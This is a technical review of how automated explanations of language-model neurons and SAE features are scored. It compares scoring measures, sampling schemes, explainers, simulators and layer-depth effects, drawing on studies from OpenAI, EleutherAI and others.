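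Detection and fuzzing were meant to improve on simulation scoring by treating the description as a classifier. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* objects that simulation scoring concentrates on activating texts, even though fewer than one in 10,000 of the relevant texts activate a given SAE feature. But randomly chosen texts that don't activate the feature are easy to reject under any method, so they are a weak test of precision. EleutherAI acknowledges that its own methods also lean towards recall for this reason.

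### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used these two failures to test the scoring measures. Both tests start with labels marking which inputs fit the correct description of a neuron. The missing-labels test erases half of the labels at random, which mimics a description that is too narrow, such as "black cats" for a neuron that fires on all cats. The extra-labels test adds as many wrong labels as there were right ones, which mimics a description that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change.

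They ran both tests on 18 measures, using real units from vision and language models as well as simulated on/off neurons. A score counts as lower if it falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a measure has to fall for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Five passed:

- Pearson correlation
- cosine similarity, which is correlation without first subtracting the averages
- F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R)
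- intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs that are both active and labelled divided by the number that are either
- AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall

The percentages below are the shares of real units whose score fell.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
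| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |

Pearson correlation passes with uniform sampling and fails with top-and-random sampling, so the failure comes from the sampling rather than the formula. The other measures that fail include Anthropic's Spearman correlation, EleutherAI's balanced accuracy, and the AUC that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses for detection and fuzzing. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen active example ranks above a silent one.

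With top-and-random sampling, the score often failed to fall in the extra-labels test when a simulated neuron fired rarely. It fell in every trial when the neuron fired on half of the inputs, in 92.8% of trials at one input in ten, 22.6% at one in a hundred and 0.1% at one in ten thousand. The test used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, and a wrong label can lower the score only if it is on one of the random inputs. When the neuron fires on one input in a hundred, the extra labels cover another 1% of inputs. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one of these is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, close to the observed 22.6%.

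OpenAI's method uses more random tokens, so it should do better than this test suggests. By the same reasoning, if a description is twice as broad as it should be, 320 random tokens would reveal this 96% of the time for a neuron with density 0.01, but only 27% of the time for one with density 0.001.

Because random extra labels may not resemble real mistakes, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test on the output neurons of an image classifier, replacing each correct category with the next broader one in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Top-and-random correlation fell for 70% of neurons, compared with 47% for random labels, but this was still too few to pass the test. In another experiment, they checked whether each measure ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units whose function is known. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, ordinary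 correlation averaged 0.88 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Most of these units were output neurons, which may differ from the hidden neurons whose explanations are usually scored.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. It shows that a measure gives a lower score to a worse description of the same neuron, but not that scores are comparable between neurons of different densities. F1 passes both tests, yet for the simulator in the first table it would fall from 0.87 at a density of 0.1 to 0.08 at 0.001.

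### Weaker activations

A description based on the strongest activations may also miss much of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron, and calculated the share of the neuron's total effect that came from the top-ranked images.

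| Images included, strongest activations first | Share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The strongest activations matter more than average ones, especially in later layers, but they make up a small part of the total. Weaker activations can also correspond to a different concept. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A description that mentioned only snow would fit the top images well but miss the animals. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "2.8 × snowmobile + 2.6 × ski", with weights fitted to the whole range of activations.

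These percentages don't apply directly to language models, again because of density. If a neuron is exactly zero on all but one token in a thousand, setting it to zero changes nothing on the other 999, so its entire effect comes from the top 0.1% of tokens. Five top excerpts can still misrepresent the weaker firings within that 0.1%, but they leave out far less of the neuron's activity than they do in ResNet-50. Neurons with GELU are almost never exactly zero, so the critique applies much more strongly to them. Switching from GELU to a top-k rule may therefore improve top-and-random scores partly because it removes the weak activations that a description would otherwise have to cover. Whether that makes the model more interpretable depends on whether the removed activations mattered to its predictions or moved into other neurons.

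### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to keep oversampling active text and then correct for it. Oikarinen and colleagues note that top-and-random sampling can pass the extra-labels test if each example is weighted by how common its kind is in ordinary text. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* applies this approach to image models. A model that needs little compute guesses which images show the concept, and the study uses these guesses and the neuron's activations to oversample the images likely to affect the correlation most. It then weights each image by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias from oversampling. This matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

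For text, the correction works poorly when the random half is small, because a single token can roughly halve the score. If a neuron has density 0.001 and its description predicts all of its firings, the corrected score is 1 when the simulator raises no false alarms in 320 random tokens. One false alarm raises the estimated false-alarm rate to about 0.3%, three times the neuron's firing rate, and lowers the corrected score to 0.49. The weighting that Bricken and colleagues tried depended just as heavily on its few random excerpts.

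Another option is to give the scorer harder negative examples. Instead of random silent text, it receives text that resembles the neuron's active text, such as plain uses of "stop" for the "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI looked for such text among examples that activate other SAE features pointing in similar directions. The method didn't properly account for features that fire together, and EleutherAI left the results in an appendix. Getting a language model to write these examples is also difficult, because models are not good at producing text that almost contains a concept.

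Hard negatives are best suited to comparing two descriptions of the same neuron, since both are tested on the same examples. Comparing models is less straightforward because each neuron gets its own negatives. A model with many closely related neurons would have harder negatives than a model whose neurons are all different, and could score lower for that reason alone.

Reporting precision and recall separately would at least show which kind of error a description makes, but the simulator would have to read much more text. If a description applies to one token in 5,000 of ordinary text, a simulator has to read about 50,000 tokens to see ten cases, more than 150 times as many as in the random half of OpenAI's sample. Gao and colleagues considered this too expensive with GPT-4 and used a cheaper method called Neuron to Graph. It takes texts that activate a feature, finds the shortest ending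 of each that still activates it, and replaces any words that don't matter with wildcards. The result is a set of short word patterns instead of an English description.

With these patterns, SAEs that used a top-k rule had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs with similar sparsity, but a little over 0.9 times the precision. A single combined score would not have shown the loss of precision. Word patterns cannot express a topic or a tone, however, and density affects this measure too, because features that fire on a large share of tokens are trivial to explain when almost any pattern will be right most of the time.

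A final proposal is to weight each neuron's score by its firing rate when averaging. This would stop a model from looking interpretable because it has many sparse, easily described neurons, when a few dense ones account for much of its activity. Suppose that 990 neurons with a firing rate of 0.001 score 0.5 and ten with a firing rate of 0.1 score 0.1. The plain average is 0.50, but the weighted average is 0.30, because the ten dense neurons account for half of all firings. Weighting does not correct the individual scores, which still depend on firing rate and on the texts. It also requires a threshold for what counts as firing, which is arbitrary for GELU, and it assumes that a neuron's importance is proportional to its firing rate.

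## Experiments that change the explainer, the simulator or the settings

A low explanation score has at least three possible causes. The neuron may not respond to anything a short description could capture. The explainer may have missed a pattern. Or the simulator may have applied a good description badly. One run of the pipeline cannot distinguish these causes, so researchers keep the subject model fixed and change one part of the pipeline at a time. If a neuron's score rises when another explainer describes it, the earlier score reflected the old explainer as well as the neuron.

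### Better explainers and the human baseline

OpenAI reported the earliest experiments of this kind in 2023. More capable explainers earned higher scores on average, but even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own description and revised it using the neuron's activations on them. The neurons stayed the same, so these gains show that the first descriptions had missed something.

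The 2023 version of GPT-4 is a weak explainer by today's standards, and for SAE features the gap between model-written and human-written explanations soon narrowed. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that larger explainers scored higher, but that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than Llama 3.1 70B. Explanations from both models scored about as well as human-written ones.

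A plateau like this might mean that the remaining low-scoring features are obscure, but it could have other causes. The researchers had not optimised their prompts for Claude, which may have limited its performance. The explainer also read excerpts of only 32 tokens, so it would have missed features that depend on longer stretches of text. Some features can be described simply by what they make the model produce, but not by the text that activates them. For example, one feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5.

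Individual cases can show that the explainer was at fault. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares a specially trained explainer with the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts generated from that description did not activate it at all. The trained explainer identified the Dart programming language and some of its core objects, and texts generated from its description activated the feature strongly. Neuronpedia described another feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but the actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. This test needs no simulator, because the subject model itself processes the generated texts. It shows that these two features are not obscure, but two chosen examples do not show how often descriptions fail in this way.

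### Prompt wording

Lee and colleagues kept the simulator fixed and changed how the explainer's prompt presented the evidence. OpenAI's original format lists every token with its activation. Summary, the simplest alternative from Lee and colleagues, shows the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. They tested these two formats and three others on neurons in GPT-2 XL.

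| Explainer | Neurons | Original prompt | Summary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Random | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | Random | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| GPT-3.5 | Published score above 0.35 | 0.242 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4 | Published score above 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.225 |

Rewording the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons by 30% but barely changed GPT-4's. The benefit of a stronger explainer therefore depends on the prompt. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 0.025 to the average score with the original format and nothing with the Summary format.

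Human ratings suggest that simulation scores may understate GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 as an explainer. Five of the authors rated descriptions of neurons with published scores above 0.35, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced each description. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5's descriptions averaged 3.49 and GPT-4's averaged 4.37. Simulation scores for neurons of this kind were no higher with GPT-4, possibly because the simulator, a version of GPT-3.5, was unable to make use of the better descriptions. The comparison is loose because the two explainers described different samples of neurons.

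Lee and colleagues also tested explainers on puzzles, which are 19 activation patterns that OpenAI made up, each with a known correct explanation. The test uses no real neurons and no simulator, and measures how similar the explainer's answer is to the correct one. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.842 and GPT-4 0.856, with standard errors of about 0.005. Because every puzzle has a correct explanation, a wrong answer can't be due to an uninterpretable neuron, but made-up patterns may be tidier than real ones.

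The choice of excerpts also changes the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared descriptions based only on a feature's strongest activations with descriptions based on its whole activation range. Those based on the strongest activations were more concise and better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the weaker activations. They scored lower on average because the scoring set sampled all ten bands of activation strength equally.

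### Simulators, judges and fine-tuned explainers

Changing only the model that applies the description can move scores more than rewording the prompt did. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports average scores of 0.125, 0.160 and 0.197 for three simulators given the same explanations and texts for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. EleutherAI found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B for the same descriptions, but that the two gave similar distributions of fuzzing and detection scores. Fuzzing and detection use yes-or-no questions, which are evidently easier for the model, though smaller scorers lowered those scores too.

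Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tried to separate bad descriptions from features with several meanings by replacing the single score with four measures:

- Clarity is high if texts that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more than random text does.
- Responsiveness is high if, in natural text, the feature is more active where the described concept is present.
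- Purity is high if the strongest activations occur only where the concept is present.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature's activation makes the subject model write about the concept.

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Purity and responsiveness were high and clarity was low, because most sentences about belts do not activate the feature. The fault was in the description, which was too broad. Another feature's description captured its main concept, but purity was low because the feature also fired strongly on unrelated text. Puri and colleagues call this feature polysemantic. Low purity alone does not prove that, since a description that is too narrow would also lower purity.

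These measures also depend on the strength of the model that judges the texts. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings as the reference. Of the texts that GPT-4o rated as clearly containing the concept, Llama 3.2 1B agreed on 21% and a compressed Llama 3.3 70B agreed on 93%.

In 2024 the research lab Transluce fine-tuned its own explainers and simulators. Puri and colleagues examined Transluce's descriptions for 1,000 random neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. The top tenth by simulation score were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions, which came from an ordinary prompted explainer, had slightly lower clarity than Transluce's but much higher responsiveness and purity. They attribute this to Transluce's training, which rewarded descriptions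 for their simulation scores. The comparison favored their own descriptions, because they had used FADE to improve the prompts. It still shows a risk that a fine-tuned explainer will learn to raise the score without describing the neuron more fully.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

Even a perfect explainer would have trouble capturing a polysemantic neuron in one short description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several language-model agents. One agent proposes broad explanations from the texts that activate the neuron most. Another splits these into separate conditions, and a clustering step groups the conditions into distinct meanings. A refinement agent then rewrites one description for each meaning over up to five rounds, generating eight candidates per round. A simulator based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores the candidates, and the agent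 keeps the best.

Liu and colleagues tested four layers in each of three models, using the 200 neurons in each layer that fire most often. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Subject model | Meanings per neuron | Score without refinement | Score with refinement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.404 | 0.456 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.527 | 0.613 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.474 | 0.573 | 0.100 |

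The gains show that the unrefined descriptions missed some predictable behavior. Some of the gain may be specific to this simulator, because the agent selects for the same score that the table reports. Liu and colleagues compare their system's scores only with those of a version without the refinement step, so the table does not show how much splitting the meanings helped.

Splitting a neuron's meanings changes what the score measures, because the method aims to fit each description to the texts that belong to its own meaning. Suppose a rarely firing neuron has five equally common meanings and a description covers one of them perfectly. The description predicts a fifth of the firings with no false alarms, so its correlation over all text is about √0.2, or 0.45. On text for that meaning alone, the correlation would be 1. A neuron with five clear meanings could therefore score as high as a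 neuron with one. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe everything a neuron does, but it would make the score unsuitable for comparing which model's neurons have fewer meanings.

### Corpus, draw, explainer and wording compared

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares several of these influences using SAE features in Pythia-160M and the multilingual Swiss model Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. It varies one factor at a time: four corpora, five random draws of example texts, two explainers, three paraphrases of each description and three types of SAE. Gemini Flash does all the scoring. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variance comes from each factor.

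| Source of variance | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 39% | 60% | 46% |
| Draw of texts | 50% | 47% | 20% | 17% |
| Explainer | 5% | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Paraphrase | 4% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Type of SAE | 2% | 3% | 1% | 15% |

For simulation on Pythia, the paper's main text gives the somewhat different shares mentioned earlier, such as 59% for the draw. Corpus and draw dominate in both sets of figures, but the shares depend on how different the tested options were. The corpora ranged from general web text to computer code, whereas the two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, were small models of similar ability. The explainer's 5% share reflects the effect of swapping one such model for the other. It does not measure the effect of moving from GPT-3.5 to a current frontier model.

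The study also measures how well individual features keep their scores when a setting changes. It uses the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every feature keeps its score and around 0 if differences between features do not persist. For simulation on Pythia, the correlation was 0.86 across paraphrases, 0.57 across explainers, 0.03 across corpora and −0.02 across draws. The published overlap figures imply that the two explainers shared four of their ten highest-scoring features under simulation and only one under detection.

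A feature's simulation score can vary widely even when the explainer's description barely changes. On all five draws, the explainer described one Pythia feature in nearly the same words, as algebraic equations and similar expressions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. The variation must have come from the scoring texts or from how the simulator handled them, so comparing the descriptions would not have revealed it.

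*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes average scores as mostly stable, but its own simulation averages for the five draws are not:

| Draw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

The averages for the two models rise and fall together. Independent noise in each feature would mostly cancel over so many features, so it would not produce this pattern. Each draw takes ten texts at random from the hundred that activate a feature most, and a shared random seed that picks the same ranks from every feature's list could make the averages move together. Part of the near-zero reliability across draws therefore comes from a shift that affects all features alike. The shift can't explain all of it, because it would leave the order of the features unchanged, and the top tens overlapped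 no more than expected by chance.

### Does a fixed pipeline preserve rankings?

Scores from papers that used different explainers, simulators or texts are not comparable. A researcher who scored Pythia on draw 3 and Apertus on draw 2 would conclude that Apertus was ahead by 0.38, although the two are within 0.07 of each other on any single draw.

Defenders of model-level scores can reply that only the relative scores matter. If both models go through the same pipeline, a weak explainer or an unlucky draw lowers both scores, and the more interpretable model still scores higher. The five draws give this argument some support, since Pythia leads on four and trails by only 0.004 on the other. Using the same draw for both models removes most of the variation that made the cross-paper comparison unusable.

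The reply holds only if a change of pipeline affects both models about equally. In the NeuronScope results, refinement added twice as much to Qwen's scores as to Llama's, and the average gap between them grew from 0.07 to 0.12. The order of the three models' averages stayed the same. At the third layer tested, however, Llama and Qwen were nearly level without refinement, at 0.464 and 0.461, while Qwen led by 0.562 to 0.516 with it.

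Changing the scoring method can move a type of SAE from last place to first. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* kept the other settings fixed and scored three types on Apertus: a standard ReLU SAE, a BatchTopK SAE, which applies a top-k rule across a batch of tokens, and a Matryoshka SAE, which trains its features in nested groups. Under simulation, BatchTopK scored lowest, at 0.508, against 0.675 for Matryoshka and 0.637 for the ReLU SAE. Under detection, it scored highest, at 0.700, against about 0.62 for the others. On Pythia, Matryoshka was last under simulation and first, by a small margin, under detection. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that it is hard to find any statistically significant differences between SAE types using automated scores.

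A ranking could stay the same on every rerun and still be wrong. If one model's neurons respond to single words and another's depend on a topic introduced 200 tokens earlier, a pipeline that uses 32-token excerpts will favour the first model on every draw, so rerunning it will not reveal the bias. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* states that it tests whether scores are consistent, not whether they capture interpretability.

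The study proposes checking stability by repeating the scoring under several draws and reporting whether the intraclass correlation reaches 0.5 and whether the overlap between top features is at least twice the chance level. These thresholds are suited to picking out particular features. To support a claim about two models, it makes more sense to repeat the whole comparison on shared draws, with explainers and simulators of different strength, and report the gap between the models' scores each time. If the same model scores higher in every repetition, that is much better evidence than a small standard error from one pipeline.

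### Evaluating features without explanations

Another option is to leave out the explainer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell active examples from inactive ones, even if no short description of the feature exists.

In their main test, intruder detection, a person or language model reads five 32-token excerpts and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four all activate it with similar strength, while the intruder activates other features. Markers highlight the active tokens in the four real examples and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The feature's score is the share of correct answers, with 20% expected from guessing.

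Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The best automated score in EleutherAI's earlier study had a correlation of 0.69, but people in that study had performed a different task from the models. Claude tended to rate features as less interpretable than people did, so it was probably not relying on patterns too complicated for a human to see.

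The same format can show whether a feature's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. Here all five excerpts activate the feature, but one activates it at a different strength. If the feature only marked the presence of one thing, the odd one out would be impossible to find. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time, but did no better than chance when most of the examples were weak.

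Intruder detection rules out the explainer as a cause of a low score, but the score still depends on the evaluator's ability. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with human scores, compared with 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.84 for Claude. Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs much less compute, using a 22-million-parameter embedding model that turns each text into a vector. The test checks whether a new active example lies closer to other active examples than to inactive ones. Its correlation with human scores was only 0.48, probably because such a small model captures the general context better than the particular token that activates the feature.

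The test penalises polysemantic neurons heavily. If a neuron has two equally common and unrelated meanings, four random active excerpts all share one meaning only one time in eight. Otherwise the evaluator sees a mixture in which the intruder may not stand out. Intruder detection is therefore a fairly direct measure of whether a neuron has a single meaning, but it is much less sensitive to how precisely the evaluator has identified that meaning. For the neuron that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop", an evaluator who noticed only the word "stop" would still spot an intruder about cookery, without having to decide whether "bus stop" belongs with the rest.

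## Scores by layer, model size and training time

Researchers can measure how much of a score comes from the pipeline by changing the pipeline while keeping the subject model fixed. They can also keep the pipeline fixed and compare scores across layers, model sizes or checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive points in its training. Models with different architectures often differ in depth or training too, and those differences can change a model-level score even if the architecture has no effect.

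### OpenAI's results for larger models

In 2023 OpenAI reported that its method works poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Atkinson and Feucht's summary of the full paper says that scores fall in deeper layers and "plummet" as the subject model grows. Bills and colleagues ran separate experiments on the subject model's size and its training time.

OpenAI's suggestion would explain the effect of model size by depth. Larger models usually have more layers, so a greater share of their neurons is far from the input. But larger models also predict text better and usually have wider layers, and either difference could change the neurons within a given layer. If depth were the only cause, a layer in the large model would score the same as the corresponding layer in the small one.

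### Later layer profiles

Not all later studies found that scores fall with depth. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored all 458,752 MLP neurons in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the Transluce pipeline with its fine-tuned explainer and simulator. The pipeline writes 25 descriptions of each neuron and keeps the one that scores highest on 20 top excerpts and five random ones. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose.

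The same pattern appeared with two other explainers on a sample of 2,000 neurons. This is weaker support than independent tests would give, because each of the later two explainers learned from its predecessor's best descriptions and the same simulator graded all three.

In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, Choi and colleagues found two peaks in the distribution of scores, one for neurons with good descriptions and one for neurons with poor ones, a difference that the average scores obscure.

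Most layers in Llama-3.1-8B had a typical score near or above 0.5, whereas most layers in OpenAI's study had one near 0. Llama-3.1-8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, so the comparison seems to contradict OpenAI's finding about size, but the pipelines are too different to tell. Using the same descriptions for a sample of 100 neurons, Choi and colleagues got an average score of 0.61 with their fine-tuned simulator and 0.38 with an ordinary Llama 70B. The differences between layers are more trustworthy than the scores themselves, since every layer went through the same pipeline. But those differences could partly reflect activation density, if neurons in some layers fire more rarely than in others.

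For SAE features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found nearly the opposite of OpenAI's pattern, with scores that were lower in the earliest layers and constant after the first few. But Atkinson and Feucht describe another method, SASC, whose scores got worse in the later layers of BERT, an older language model. SASC has a language model write text that fits a description, then measures how much more strongly the unit responds to that text than to ordinary text.

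### Why late layers might score low

Neurons in late layers may score low because they are more polysemantic. If so, the decline should shrink or disappear for units built to have one meaning each. The flat profile for SAE features fits this prediction. The BERT result does not, because the units in that study were also features from a sparse dictionary, a forerunner of today's SAEs. Neither result is decisive, since the studies used different subject models and scores.

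Late neurons might instead respond to single, more abstract concepts. A neuron in an early layer can respond to little more than a word and its neighbours, but a late one can use everything the earlier layers have computed about the passage. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that describing a feature by its inputs means approximating all the computation that leads up to it. OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons may represent concepts people have no words for.

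Choi and colleagues provide a little evidence that some neurons are hard for anyone to describe. A human expert wrote descriptions for their 100 neurons and tended to score poorly on the same neurons as the automated explainer. However, the same simulator was used to score both sets of descriptions, so both could have scored poorly on the same neurons because the simulator was bad at applying abstract descriptions.

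It is also possible that many late neurons resemble the reputation feature in Gemma 2 9B, which is easy to describe only by its effect on the model's output. A neuron near the end of the network has few layers after it, so it can affect little besides the next token, and the contexts in which it does so may have little else in common.

### Describing neurons by their effect on the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of describing a neuron or SAE feature by its output. Both give an explainer a list of tokens instead of activating texts.

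VocabProj starts from v, the vector that the neuron adds to the token's running vector when it fires. At the end of a language model, a matrix W_U converts the running vector into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. VocabProj applies the same step directly to the neuron's vector:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector before this step. The neuron most promotes the tokens with the largest entries in w and suppresses those with the smallest. The explainer receives the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens. The calculation is a single matrix multiplication and requires no text.

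TokenChange holds the neuron at a high activation while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' logits change most on average.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues graded the descriptions with two tests. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passes if the first group activates the neuron more on average. In the output test, the researchers hold the neuron at a high activation while the subject model writes text, then repeat this with two other randomly chosen neurons. A judge model reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

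The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, for 2,560 MLP neurons spread evenly over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Basis of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Activating texts, best description by simulation score | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three descriptions joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |

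The second row uses Transluce's descriptions, which were selected for their high explanation scores. They did best on the input test but were only about six percentage points better than guessing on the output test. A high explanation score is therefore little help in predicting how a neuron affects the model's output.

The output-based descriptions also failed more than half the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the running vector only gradually, which would make the effect of any one unit hard to see. Descriptions passed the output test more often for features from SAEs trained on the running vector. In Gemma-2 2B, 49.2% of descriptions from activating texts passed, as did 56.5% of those from VocabProj and 66.9% of those that joined all three descriptions.

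VocabProj's results on the output test improved gradually with depth. This fits the idea that late neurons are best described by their output, but the trend could also come from the method itself. VocabProj skips every layer between the neuron and the end of the model, which is most of the network for an early neuron and very little of it for a late one.

The two kinds of description can also be complementary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 SAE features whose descriptions had passed both tests:

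- 41% of the pairs were similar.
- In 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together.
- In another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description.
- 13% had no clear relation.

A blog version of the paper *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B, which has 26 layers. The feature fires on words such as "inauguration", "election" and "funeral", and it promotes words such as "week", "day" and "year". This suggests that it helps the model produce phrases like "election year". An explanation score would test only the description of the words the feature fires on.

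If many low-scoring units are of this kind, low-scoring units should tend to have clear effects on the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tested this in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B with an intervention score, which measures how much easier a description of a feature's effect is to guess from text that the model wrote while the feature was artificially active. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. The correlation was weak and came from a single layer, so it does not show that such features explain why scores fall with depth. A direct test would take low-scoring neurons from every layer and check whether output descriptions succeed more often in late layers.

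Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate units with no explanation score, which never fire on the sampled text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 apparently dead SAE features and used their output descriptions and token lists to write prompts that might activate them. This worked for 62% of the features trained on the running vector, but only 9% of those trained on MLP outputs. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one token, so these features may still matter little on ordinary text.

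### Depth as a confound

Whatever the cause, a layer trend can create a difference between two models whose layers are equally interpretable. Suppose that in any model the first six layers average 0.30 and all later layers average 0.10, with the same number of neurons in every layer of a model. The model-level scores are then

12 layers: (6 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.10) / 12 = 0.20

24 layers: (6 × 0.30 + 18 × 0.10) / 24 = 0.15

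The smaller model scores a third higher overall, even though each of its layers scores the same as the corresponding layer in the larger model. A 48-layer model would score 0.125, and adding more layers could never bring the average below 0.10. So if scores kept dropping steeply as models grew, something other than the number of layers would have to be lowering them.

The obvious remedy is to compare matching layers, which can be done in two ways. Matching by layer number pairs layer 6 of one model with layer 6 of the other, on the assumption that what a layer does depends on how many layers come before it. Matching by relative depth pairs layer 6 of a 12-layer model with layer 12 of a 24-layer model, on the assumption that a deeper model spreads the same stages of processing over more layers.

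The wrong choice can create a false difference between the models' scores or reverse a real one. The table adds a second hypothetical case, in which the first half of any model's layers averages 0.30 and the second half 0.10. Each cell gives the 12-layer model's score, then the 24-layer model's.

| Layers compared | First six layers score 0.30 | First half scores 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.20 |
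| Layers 1 to 12 of each | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.30 |
| First half of each | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Second half of each | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 |

In the first world, absolute matching correctly shows no difference, while relative matching makes the smaller model score higher. In the second, relative matching gives the correct result, while absolute matching makes the larger model score higher. Scoring only one layer is even riskier. In the first world, the middle layers of the two models, layers 6 and 12, would score 0.30 and 0.10.

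Measured profiles can help show whether layers should be matched by absolute position or by relative depth. Llama's average score was lowest at layer 11 of 32. In a 48-layer model from the same family, the lowest score should be near layer 11 if absolute position matters and near layer 16 or 17 if relative depth does. The last few layers may fit neither pattern, because their role depends on how close they are to the output. The simplest solution is to train both models with the same depth and width when testing a new activation function. When that is impossible, a score for every layer is much more informative than one average.

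### Matching training time and loss

Language models tend to learn which words are common, and which words follow each other, before they learn patterns that span a paragraph. If simulators are better at predicting neurons that respond to single words, a half-trained model could score higher than a fully trained model of the same shape because it has not yet learned the longer patterns.

Suppose an ordinary model scores 0.20 when its loss is 3.2, and 0.18 after more training lowers its loss to 3.0. A new design learns more slowly, so after the same total number of tokens its loss is 3.2 and its score is 0.20. The new design scores 0.02 higher at equal training time, but the two models score the same at equal loss, so the new design has shown no advantage in interpretability.

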